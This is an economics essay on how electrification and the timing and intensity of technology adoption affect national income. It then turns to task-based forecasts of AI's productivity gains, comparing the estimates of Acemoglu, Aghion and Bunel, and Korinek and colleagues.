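Several countries have recently connected rural households to electricity on a large scale. Hsu and Van Vuren (2023), in *Can Mass Electrification Still Cause Structural Change*, note that the results of electrification studies differ between countries. Two of the most careful studies found very little effect.

*Is the Electricity Sector a Weak Link in Development?* (Colmer, Lagakos and Shu, 2024, revised 2026) summarises two studies of electrification. In Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram ran a randomised trial of grid connections. Households showed negligible demand for them, and those who got a connection at little or no cost saw limited economic gains. In India, Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas studied a national programme that brought power to rural areas. They found no change in household consumption after five years, and their estimate was precise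 enough to rule out a large effect.

The Kenyan results differ from those for American farms partly because researchers measured different things. Lewis and Severnini would also have found very little if they had looked only at local incomes in the first years. But households in the Kenyan trial showed little demand for a connection, so unmeasured comforts at home can't explain the whole difference.

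Appliances probably explain more. A connection is worth little to a family that owns nothing to plug in. In the 1930s the American government offered cheap loans for wiring and appliances, and virtually every household could use electricity. Few Kenyan villagers can get such loans, and a shortage of cash may also have lowered what they offered to pay. Work on Ethiopia by Niclas Moneke, which Colmer and colleagues cite, found that electricity and roads complement each other. A village with power but no road has few customers for what it makes.

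The remaining difference is time. Five years is short compared with the American evidence, where early counties kept growing for decades. Kenyan and Indian villages may eventually show larger effects, but there is no evidence of this yet.

### No electricity and worse electricity

The rollout studies all compare places with each other. Colmer and colleagues instead studied electricity's effect on a whole economy, using a model of 100 countries' power sectors. They asked whether electricity is a "weak link", a sector that holds back all the others because nothing can replace it. For example, a factory with excellent machines can't produce anything without power.

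The poorest countries turn labour, capital and fuel into electricity about 75% as efficiently as the United States, while their economies as a whole are about 20% as efficient. Power companies in poor countries are therefore closer to the American level than most of the businesses they supply. Their clearest weakness is that they lose 22% of their electricity to heat in the wires and theft, compared with 7% in rich countries.

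Colmer and colleagues then asked what would happen if every country produced electricity as efficiently as the best. For the poorer half of countries, efficiency would improve by 60% on average, and GDP would rise by about 1.7% in the long run. Only Ethiopia, Kenya, Haiti, Jamaica and Nicaragua would gain 4% or more. Getting rid of power cuts and other problems in selling electricity would add 2.2% on average, with gains above 10% in Ethiopia and Kenya, which had the longest cuts. These gains are useful but far from the transformation that development banks often promise.

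A rule of thumb from the economist Charles Hulten gives nearly the same answer. It multiplies the improvement in a sector by the sector's sales as a share of GDP. Electricity sales are around 4% of GDP, so a 45% improvement should raise GDP by a bit less than 2%.

Such small numbers are compatible with the idea that modern life depends on electricity, because the model's main experiments compare a poor power supply with a good one, while the idea is about having none. A simple calculation shows how much the two cases can differ. Suppose an economy uses 4% of its resources to make electricity, and every unit of output needs a fixed amount of power. If each unit of electricity takes more resources to make, the economy has to move resources into power and has less left for everything else.

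| Cost of electricity | Output | Share of resources that goes into electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 4% |
| 2 times normal | 96 | 8% |
| 4.35 times normal | 88 | 15% |
| 20 times normal | 57 | 45% |
| No source of power at any cost | 0 | – |

Doubling the cost of power reduces the economy's output by 4%. Power from a firm's own generator costs on average 4.35 times as much as power from the grid, a figure Colmer and colleagues took from World Bank and other data. This suggests that a country that had to run on generators instead of a grid would lose about 12% of its output in this example. At twenty times the normal cost, the loss is more than 40%. Losing the grid is thus much worse than having a bad one, and how much worse depends on the next-best alternative.

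The calculation leaves out investment. Colmer and colleagues included it, and it makes the losses at the bottom of the table larger. In a simplified version of their model, where nothing at all can replace electricity, the long-run gain in GDP from a 1% improvement in the power sector is

gain in GDP = ½ × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) per cent

where *s* is the true cost of electricity as a share of GDP, including the cost of power cuts. (The ½ comes from assuming that capital earns a third of income in the rest of the economy.) When *s* is 4%, the gain is 0.02%. When *s* is 41%, it is 0.35%, and when *s* is 80%, it is 2%. Each improvement is worth more to a country whose power is so poor that it absorbs much of the economy.

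They tested this in the full model by giving every country a power sector only 5% as productive as its real one. Raising that sector's productivity by 45% then nearly doubled GDP in the average country. Cheaper power made it worth investing in machines again, and capital outside the power sector grew almost tenfold. But electricity in this hypothetical world accounts for 41% of GDP and employs nearly 11% of workers, compared with about 4% and 0.4% in the real world, so no country in their data is close to that situation.

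Their conclusion is therefore about countries that already have a power industry and want a better one. They left out the extension of electricity to households that have none, partly because the results from Kenya and India were so modest. A household without a connection also differs from a country without electricity, because unconnected Kenyan villagers can still buy medicines made in factories that run on electricity, and use a clinic or a mobile network that depends on it. The trial measured the value of the last connections to an existing system, which is bound to be much lower than the average value of the system.

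The model is also relevant to countries that lose a technology after adopting it. Colmer and colleagues simulated a fall in each country's electricity productivity, with workers and capital unable to move. Every country lost considerably more than Hulten's rule predicts. In the short run, a factory without power can do little because it no longer has a steam engine to use instead.

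## Evidence from countries that adopted late

Most countries get a major technology some years after the leaders, and the cost depends on how they use it. Economists can study this with records of how some thirty technologies spread through more than a hundred countries over two centuries. They can also study Europe, which got the computer at about the same time as the United States but benefited less from it.

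### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a technology raises a country's income by 10%, phased in evenly over ten years, and a second country follows the same path five years behind. The gap between them widens by one point a year and reaches 5 points in year five. It stays at 5 points until year ten, when the leader has its full 10%, then shrinks to zero by year fifteen. The yearly gaps add up to half of one year's GDP.

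A quicker way to get this total is to multiply the size of the gain by the length of the delay, which is 10% of a year's GDP five times over. The answer is the same whether the gain takes three years to arrive or thirty, as long as both countries follow the same path. (The sum ignores interest and other growth.)

If the technology instead permanently raises the annual growth rate by one percentage point, a country that adopts it five years late ends up about 5% poorer than it would have been, and stays that way. Over fifty years the loss adds up to more than two years' income.

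A country that adopts late may buy an improved version of the technology and catch up faster, as Latin American countries did with railways, or it may never use the technology as heavily as the leader does. The table includes both possibilities and assumes that half the use brings half the gain.

| What the country misses | Gap in year 5, % | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 50 | Total loss by year 50, years of GDP |
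|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% gain, five years late | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same, but the gain takes five years to arrive instead of ten | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same as the first row, but with half the use | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| One extra point of growth a year, five years late | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |

A country that adopts a technology late and keeps using it half as much as the leader can lose as much as it would from missing a growth effect, even if the technology raises only the level of output and not its growth rate.

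A country can also fall behind permanently if it adopts every new technology late. Suppose the leader's income grows by 2% a year because new technologies keep arriving, and a follower gets each of them ten years later. The follower recovers from each delay, but by then it is late with a newer technology. It always produces what the leader produced ten years earlier, so it stays 18% poorer until the lag shrinks.

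The same lag costs more when the leader grows faster. Before the Industrial Revolution, when Western Europe grew 0.2% a year, a ten-year lag would have made a country only 2% poorer. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from a philanthropic funder, gives the example of Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. If the leader's growth later slows, the gap closes because the follower is still in its own period of faster growth, but if the leader's faster growth lasts, the gap remains.

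### Working out when a technology arrived

Most countries have no counts of how many firms or households had adopted steamships or telephones by a given year, but long series exist for ship tonnage and the number of telephones. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used such series to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They measured each lag from the year of invention, so even the United States has one, and found an average of 45 years.

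They inferred the dates from the shape of the curves. When a technology is new to a country, its use grows very fast, and then the growth settles down to a steady trend. Comin and Hobijn (2008) set this out as an equation in a draft of the same paper. In simplified form it is:

log of use = starting level + trend + effect of income + *b* × ln(years since adoption)

If *b* is 1, a technology's use grows about 10% a year faster than the trend ten years after adoption, and 2% faster after fifty years. So if a country's steamship tonnage is growing 5% a year faster than the trend, steamships probably arrived about twenty years earlier. The size of the fleet doesn't affect the estimated date, because it is part of the starting level. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and the trend from American data and assumed both were the same everywhere.

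By this method, steam and motor ships reached the United States in 1813, 25 years after the first American patent for a steamboat. They reached Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology but kept only 836 of the estimates. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Some countries' records began after the curve had flattened, and a civil war or the end of colonial rule had distorted the curve in others.

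They converted lags into income using the reasoning for a country that is late with everything. Each extra year of lag makes a country about 2% poorer, because American technology improves at a rate that raises income by about 2% a year. Across 123 countries, the income gaps with the United States predicted by this rule were about a quarter as large as the actual gaps, although the two roughly matched among rich industrial countries. A quarter may be too low, because estimates are often missing for old technologies in poor countries, where the lags were longest.

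### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet. They measured both when each technology arrived in a country and how heavily the country used it, or its intensity of use. For example, two countries can get telephones in the same year and follow curves of the same shape, but if one always has half as many telephones for its income, its intensity of use is half the other's.

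The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over time, the gap in lags narrowed while the gap in intensity widened. On the trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years. Intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about a quarter for one invented in 1983, though the intensity trend explains only about a tenth of the variation among technologies.

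Comin and Mestieri then asked how much of the growing income gap these patterns could explain. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened by a factor of 3.9. They built a model in which countries differ only in how late they adopt technologies and how intensively they use them, and in which the growth of the best available technology speeds up in 1765. The table shows the results with each change switched on and off.

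| What changes after 1820 in the model | Factor by which the income gap widens by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Neither lags nor intensity of use | 2.1 |
| Lags shrink, intensity gap stays the same | About 1 |
| Intensity gap widens, lags stay the same | 3.5 |
| Lags shrink and intensity gap widens | 2.95 |
| Actual change | 3.9 |

Non-Western countries started out adopting new technologies 42 years later than Western ones. When the leaders' growth rises from 0.2% to 2% a year, each year of that delay widens the income gap by an extra 1.8%, which compounds to a factor of about 2.1. Adoption lags later shortened, which by itself would have returned relative incomes to about their 1820 level by 2000. The gap remained because non-Western countries used new technologies less and less intensively compared with the West, even as they adopted them sooner. Lags account for about half of the divergence in the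 nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains why it continued in the twentieth.

Comin and Mestieri conclude that technology accounts for about 75% of the divergence in income, which they get by dividing the 2.95-fold divergence in their model by the 3.9-fold divergence in the data. By that measure, a model with no divergence would still account for 26%. Dividing the logs of the two factors avoids this problem and gives 79%, so their conclusion still holds.

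It is unclear why the gap in technology use between rich and poor countries widened. Newer technologies do not generally need more capital than older ones, and whether a technology was general-purpose made no apparent difference. Geography has not changed, and poor countries' institutions have become closer in quality to those of rich countries, so neither seems to explain the widening.

The gap in use may have started to close for mobile networks. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and found a similar average lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53%. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in use was still wider for newer ones. The three invented later were second-, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, which developing countries used at 110%, 98% and 135%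 of the intensity of advanced economies.

These three figures measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. In the same study, the intensity for mobile phones themselves is only about 43%. Governments and phone companies in poor countries have built networks quickly, but that is only weak evidence that people there now use new technologies as much as people in rich countries do.

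### Did late adoption make countries poor?

Countries that use little technology are usually poor. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito calculated how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as other countries did. By that kind of measure, Vietnam in 1994 was 14 years behind in personal computers, because it had as many per person as the United States had in 1980. They found that these lags are closely correlated with lags in income. This correlation does not show that late adoption makes countries poor, because poverty could also delay adoption.

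There are good reasons to think that low income often delays adoption. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that does one worker's job and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, an employer who buys the robot saves $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000. Firms in poor countries also pay higher interest rates and may lack things that a new machine needs. Only 47% of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025). Getting such a country to adopt computers earlier would raise its income much less than its adoption lag suggests.

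Comin and Hobijn's estimates can't establish whether late adoption lowers a country's income or low income delays adoption. To estimate the lags in adoption, they assumed that a country's income affects its use of a given technology but not the reverse. To turn the lags into income gaps, they assumed that lags affect income. Both assumptions can hold if each technology is a small part of the economy and only all of them together have a significant effect on income. That is plausible for MRI scanners but less so for railways or electricity.

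Comin and Mestieri's model has the same weakness. It shows how large the income gap would be if the measured differences in adoption caused it. If poverty had caused the differences in adoption instead, the model would fit the history of incomes just as well.

The result also depends on their assumption about how demand rises with income. In the main version, a country with half the income would be expected to use half as much of a technology, and any further shortfall counts as low intensity of use. But when they estimated the relationship from the history of the United States, Britain and France, use rose by between 1.6% and 2% for every 1% rise in income. At 2%, a country with half the income would use only a quarter as much, simply because it was poor. With the new estimates, the share of the divergence that the model explains falls from 75% to 67%. The drop is fairly small, so the widening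 gap in use is probably more than a side effect of low incomes.

The best evidence that poverty does not force a country to adopt late comes from countries that adopted early while they were still poor. Japan's income per person was 42% of the OECD average in 1870 and 56% in 1920. Yet Comin and Hobijn found that it adopted most nineteenth-century inventions about as quickly as richer countries did, although steamships, invented much earlier, reached Japan as late as they reached Latin America. By 1980 its income per person was 26% above the OECD average. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. They adopted newer inventions about as fast as OECD countries, while their incomes grew by about 6% a year.

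Latin American countries adopted technologies from before 1950 faster than average and later ones more slowly, as their growth fell behind.

These cases show that adoption lags and growth change together, and that a government need not wait until its country is rich to adopt new technology. They cannot show how much of the growth came from the technology. Japan after 1868, for example, also got new schools, laws, taxes and banks, which would have helped its firms whatever machines they used.

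The electrification studies avoid much of this problem because where power arrived did not depend on local incomes. They found quick gains for American factories near hydroelectric plants but very little for newly connected households in Kenya. Together, the evidence suggests that 2% of income per year of lag is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, at least for a poor country that gets technologies sooner and changes nothing else.

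### Computers in Europe and the United States after 1995

Europe's experience with computers is the closest recent precedent for a rich region missing the gains of a new technology. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, especially in industries that used a lot of information technology, but European growth did not. Chaar and colleagues cite an estimate that the technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker between 1995 and 2005, which raised output per worker by about 10% to 16% over the decade.

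Late arrival can't explain the difference. Comin and Mestieri found that personal computers took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and that most of the 62 countries in their sample were within two or three years of that average. European firms could buy the same machines as American ones, but the two groups differed in how much they bought and what they got out of it.

The lack of a computer industry can't explain most of the gap between Europe and America either. In the growth accounting that Crafts collected, about two thirds of information technology's contribution to American growth in the late 1990s came from equipment that firms across the economy bought and used. The other third came from growth in total factor productivity, largely in the industries that made the equipment. A European computer industry as large as the American one would therefore have added only about that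 third, and part of the gain would have gone to foreign buyers, as it did in Ireland.

Most of the puzzle is therefore about how computers were used. Something about Europe, such as its labour laws or smaller national markets, may have made them less useful there. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) tested this explanation in *Americans Do IT Better* by looking at American multinationals' operations in Europe. Those sites faced European laws and customers, so if Europe had been the obstacle, they should have done no better with computers than other firms there.

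American multinationals in Europe got more output from their information technology than other multinationals operating there, especially in the industries behind the American productivity acceleration. Bloom and colleagues also found that when an American multinational took over a European site, the productivity of the site's computers rose. In an earlier version of their paper, they found no such rise at otherwise similar sites that multinationals from other countries took over. This makes it hard to argue that the buyers simply picked sites that were about to improve, though American buyers may have been better at spotting them.

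Bloom and colleagues then matched the computer data with a survey of management practices and traced the American advantage mainly to "people management", or how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff. A firm that installs a stock-control system, for instance, gains little if it can't move people out of the jobs the system replaces or reward those who learn to use it.

If management was the main cause, part of the gap between Europe and the United States would have existed without computers. One study based on the World Management Survey, listed in its *Original Papers*, found that American firms were on average better managed than European ones. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where family firms passed control to the eldest son. Better-managed firms were also more productive and more profitable.

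The following figures are invented, but they show why it is hard to say what Europe lost.

| Output per worker | Without computers | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with American management | 105 | 120 |
| Firms with European management | 100 | 108 |

With computers, the European firms produce 12 less than firms on the other continent. Of that gap, 5 has nothing to do with computers, so an economist who attributed the whole gap to computers would overstate their contribution by 5. The other 7 arises because computers are worth more to well-managed firms. If the European firms had never got computers, they would produce 8 less than they do with them.

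The 7 best matches what people mean when they say that Europe missed the computer revolution. European firms could not have gained it by buying computers sooner, because they already have them. Better management alone would not have been enough either, since it is worth only 5 without computers. The loss comes from not combining the two, so a government that subsidised only computers would have recovered little of it.

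The comparison of growth rates has a similar problem. European productivity grew faster than American productivity for decades after the Second World War as firms copied American methods, and this source of growth was bound to weaken as they caught up. Some of Europe's disappointing growth after 1995 might therefore have happened anyway, just as most of Australia's acceleration in the 1990s probably had little to do with computers.

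Using computers less well than the United States also probably cost Europe less than the 10% to 16% that computers contributed to American output per worker, because that figure includes returns that firms could have earned on other investments.

### Skipping stages

Governments of countries that are behind often hope to go straight to the newest technology without first paying for the older one. Mobile phones are the standard example. *Leapfrogging is rare*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, notes that the first mobile call was made in the early 1970s, but that mobile phones spread quickly through middle-income countries only in the 2000s. Low-income countries went straight to mobile phones without building much of a fixed-line network.

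By Comin and Mestieri's figures, the average country's use of fixed-line telephones was about 34% of the Western level, and its use of mobile phones was about 48%. The average lag fell from 49 years for the telephone to 14 for the mobile phone, but the gap in use closed only a little.

Other technologies have rarely followed the same pattern. In *Bridging the Technological Divide*, a World Bank book, Cirera, Comin and Cruz (2022) used a survey of firms in 11 countries, from Malawi and Burkina Faso to Poland and South Korea, and found that skipping stages was uncommon and most firms upgraded in small steps. Small firms were almost as likely as large ones to use mobile phones for business, but much less likely to have a fixed line. In food processing, however, small firms had few computers and little advanced automation, such as robots that mix and package food.

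A country can probably skip an older technology if the new one replaces it, but skipping is much harder if the new one depends on it. A mobile phone replaces a fixed line and does not need one. An automated food factory needs computers, an internet connection and staff who can use both, so a firm without them has to get them before it can automate. By this reasoning, a country with mobile payments can do without bank branches, but it still needs electricity.

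The survey evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single point in time. Cirera and colleagues had no adoption dates, so they treated large firms as early adopters and small firms as late ones. In the food-industry comparison that Chaar and colleagues reproduce, the late adopters are firms with five workers and the early adopters are firms with about a thousand or more. A bakery with five workers may never need a robot that packages food, whether it is in Malawi or Switzerland, so lacking one does not show that it is a late adopter. A country could in principle automate by building new large factories, even if its small firms never did.

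Chaar and colleagues see little room for countries to skip stages in adopting AI, since using it requires electricity, a device and a good connection. They also cite American evidence that the firms that adopt AI are mostly those that already use other digital technologies. In low-income countries in 2023, 4G networks reached 83% of people in towns and cities but only 17% in the countryside.

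## Forecasting AI's productivity gains from tasks

AI is too new for economists to compare countries that adopted it early with those that adopted it late. Most forecasters instead divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's complaint, and estimate how much AI will save on each. Their results vary widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published forecasts, lists two from 2024, one in which AI adds 0.07% a year to growth and one in which it adds 18%. The 18% comes from a scenario in which machines learn to do everything people can do.

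The 0.07% comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and many later forecasters have used his method. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers:

gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks that produce 20% of GDP, and that within ten years it would be profitable to use AI on 23% of them. AI would therefore affect 4.6% of the economy's work. It would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and since labour is 53.5% of their total cost, it would cut that total by about 14%. Multiplying 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

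The TFP gain that Acemoglu forecasts from AI is as large as four months of growth in an economy that grows by 2% a year. A social saving roughly equals a gain in TFP, so his forecast would make AI about a seventh as valuable as Fogel thought American railways were in 1890.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978, which is also the source of the rule of thumb for electricity in poor countries. In an efficient economy, a small rise in one activity's productivity raises the whole economy's TFP by the size of that rise times the activity's sales as a share of GDP.

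Suppose companies in a $100 billion economy spend $1 billion a year reviewing contracts, and AI lets them do the same reviews with 10% less labour and equipment. The lawyers and computers they no longer need can produce $100 million a year of something else. The economy gains 0.1%, which is the 10% saving multiplied by contract review's 1% share of the economy. An economist can work this out without knowing who buys the reviews or what they use them for.

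The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Wages and prices must reflect what workers and equipment would produce elsewhere, and they don't if monopolies or a shortage of credit keep firms too small. Doubling a firm's inputs must double its output, which was not true of David's plough works. The lawyers must also find other work. Finally, the improvement must be small, because a large one changes how much people spend on each activity, so multiplying by the original share of GDP gives the wrong result.

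### The tenfold gap

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and estimated a gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can enter their own numbers, compares the two forecasts. The last column below shows how much of the gap comes from each input, calculated from the logarithms of the ratios because the inputs multiply.

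| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Four fifths of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the first two inputs, which together give the share of the economy's work that people do with AI. That share is 4.6% in one forecast and 30% in the other. Fogel and Fishlow, by contrast, agreed on the quantity of freight but disagreed about the saving on each ton.

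Acemoglu's weakest input is probably the 23% he uses for the share of tasks worth automating. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, traces it to a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of when it would pay a firm to install computer vision, which recognises images. A firm that wants to use a language model can often just buy a subscription, so the share could be a good deal higher. But Aghion and Bunel's numbers are also judgments. They read the evidence as allowing anything from 0.07 percentage points a year, which is Acemoglu's forecast, to 1.24, with 0.68 in the middle.

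They also used a method that does not rely on tasks. They estimate that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade if its effect matches that of earlier technological revolutions. Crafts's figures for the United States are similar, at 0.98 points a year for electricity in the 1920s and 1.29 for information technology in the late 1990s. But those figures include the return on capital, and other countries electrified without a similar boom. The range is more plausible for a country that uses AI as well as Americans used those technologies than for the average country.

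### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, works out what three sets of inputs would mean for the United States by the start of 2030. It calls the scenarios modest, substantial and extreme, and assigns no probabilities to them.

In the model, a worker or a machine performs each instance of a task, such as one contract review, depending on which costs less. AI affects only management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. It either does the work alone, so the firm pays for computers instead of wages, or helps a worker do it faster. People who lose their jobs look for new ones, many in occupations that AI does not affect, and searching outside their own field takes longer.

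The TFP gain comes from Acemoglu's formula with slightly different inputs. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the times they do one of those tasks, and each use cuts the task's cost by 36%, or 0.45 in logs. Labour earns 60% of income, so the gain is roughly 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The full model gives 3.1%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
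|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

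The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, except that the gain takes six years instead of ten. MIT Stone Center converts the three TFP gains into 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The substantial scenario's 0.51 is a little below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses also invest more. When a company hands a task to AI, it stops paying a wage and starts paying for computers, so the economy needs more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI. Capital earns about 42% of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.6% to output. TFP adds 3.1% and higher unemployment subtracts 0.5%. Together, these effects compound to a GDP gain of 8.3%.

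Somebody has to save the money to pay for the extra capital. Korinek and colleagues also calculated the effects if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, as they might for a small country that borrows on world markets. In the substantial scenario, GDP then rises by 10% and the average wage by 5.6%. Wages are about 60% of income, so workers gain about 3% of GDP and the rest goes to whoever financed the equipment. If foreigners financed it, a small country that missed AI would have a GDP about 9% lower, but its people would lose only about 3% of their income. The TFP gain is therefore a better guide than the GDP gain to the cost of missing AI, for the same reason that social saving is a better guide than growth accounting.

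Brown (2026), in the news report *How AI might reshape the economy*, likened AI's impact in a modest scenario to the internet's, and in a substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once. By Crafts's figures, these comparisons overstate both scenarios. The modest one adds less than 0.3 points a year to GDP growth, well under a quarter of what information technology contributed in the late 1990s. The substantial one adds about 1.3 points a year on average, roughly what information technology alone contributed. But GDP growth in that scenario speeds up towards the end, reaching 5.4% in the last year, compared with 2% without AI.

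The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario would not necessarily last either. It comes largely from a period of rapid adoption, when people take up AI on half of the economy's tasks. That share cannot rise above 62% in this model, because AI does not affect the other jobs. Once people use AI for everything it can do, growth comes only from AI becoming cheaper or better at those tasks. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, partly because they leave out advances in robotics that might let machines take over physical work.

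They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and put the answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### What the formula shares with social savings

Like Fogel's estimate, a task-based forecast multiplies a cost saving by a quantity and uses an economy that never gets the technology as its counterfactual. These forecasts therefore overstate what a country would lose by getting AI five years late.

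Fogel multiplied the saving on each ton by the freight people shipped once they had railways, whereas Acemoglu multiplied the saving on each task by the amount of work people did before they had AI. In the example of imported computers, where buyers gained €625 million, Fogel's method gives €750 million and Acemoglu's gives €500 million. Because both methods hold the quantity fixed, Fogel's overstates the value of railways and task-based forecasts like Acemoglu's understate the value of AI.

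The forecasting error grows with the cost saving. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on translation and AI cuts the unit cost by 80%. If people spend the same total on translation whatever its price, they get five times as much of it.

| Method | Value of the saving, $ million |
|---|---|
| Saving on the translations people bought before AI | 80 |
| Gain in consumer surplus | 161 |
| Saving on the translations people buy with AI (Fogel's formula) | 400 |

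With a saving of 27%, the first two figures would be 27 and 31, so Acemoglu's forecast would rise by only about a sixth. The fixed quantity therefore cannot explain a tenfold gap between forecasts, although it would matter a lot if AI cut costs by 80%. Korinek and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they measure savings in logs and their full model lets spending change.

Spillovers could matter more. The figures for savings come mostly from studies of people who do their usual work faster with AI, much as some manufacturers replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the overhead shafts. An economist applying the task formula to electricity in 1900 would have counted the gain from cheaper power, perhaps 1% of national income, but missed the much larger gain from redesigned factories.

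Hornbeck and Rotemberg's work on railways is another reason to think the forecasts could be low. If many firms are still smaller than they should be, making tasks cheaper is worth more than the costs saved when it lets those firms grow. But the extra gain in the railway study came from firms using more labour, materials and capital. A firm that uses AI to do the same business with fewer staff would not produce that gain, so the result may not apply to AI.

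### Tasks that nobody did before

Some of AI's most valuable uses may be things nobody paid for before. Suppose a shopkeeper signs 20 contracts a year without legal advice, because a lawyer would charge $500 to review each one and he would pay at most $50. AI now reviews them for $5 each, so he gains $45 per contract, or $900 a year. The task formula gives zero, because nobody in his position spent anything on legal reviews. Fogel's formula gives $9,900, because it values each review at $500, which he would never have paid. Radio poses the same problem for estimates of electricity's value.

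*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this kind of objection forcefully, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, have negative social value and could raise GDP while leaving people worse off.

The objection also applies to Korinek and colleagues. In their modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, but the new tasks only give people work to do and add nothing to output beyond what the old tasks produced. The paper also leaves out the value of what people do with AI at home, most of which lies outside GDP. American farm households would have paid a quarter of their income for electricity that barely raised their measured incomes, so forecasts like these could be right about GDP and still far underestimate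 what AI is worth to people.

This probably affects a ten-year forecast less than a fifty-year one. Manufacturers needed decades to develop many of the products that made electricity so valuable at home. The delay may be shorter for AI, because software can reach its users much faster than washing machines did.

### Faster research

If AI helps scientists and engineers make discoveries, it could raise the growth rate as well as the level of income. Korinek and colleagues included this effect and found it was small by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They assumed the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so a larger economy spends more on research, about a third more by 2030 in the extreme scenario.

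That extra spending adds to the stock of ideas slowly. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so in the long run 1% more research raises the stock by only about 0.35%. The increase in the extreme scenario would eventually raise the stock by about 10%, but only 0.6% by 2030.

Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy in which machines gradually take over both research and production. They also found that growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but very slowly.

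Korinek and colleagues left out the possibility that critics care about most, that AI might speed up research on AI itself. Better models could then help build better ones, and the saving on each task would rise faster. Their paper takes this saving as an assumption, so any such progress has to be included in the inputs from the start. They say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Much of the debate over whether growth could reach double digits is about the size of this feedback, which the task formula cannot determine.

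### Bottleneck tasks

Other critics think the formula's estimate is too high, because the work AI cannot do will limit the gains from the work it can do. A builder who gets his plans and permits in minutes still has to wait for the concrete to set. As the plans become cheaper, they become a smaller part of the cost of a house, so each further improvement matters less.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily people can replace one task with another when prices change. If it is one, each task keeps the same share of total spending whatever its price, and Hulten's rule works even for large changes, provided savings are in logs. If it is below one, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive. If it is zero, people need every task in fixed proportions.

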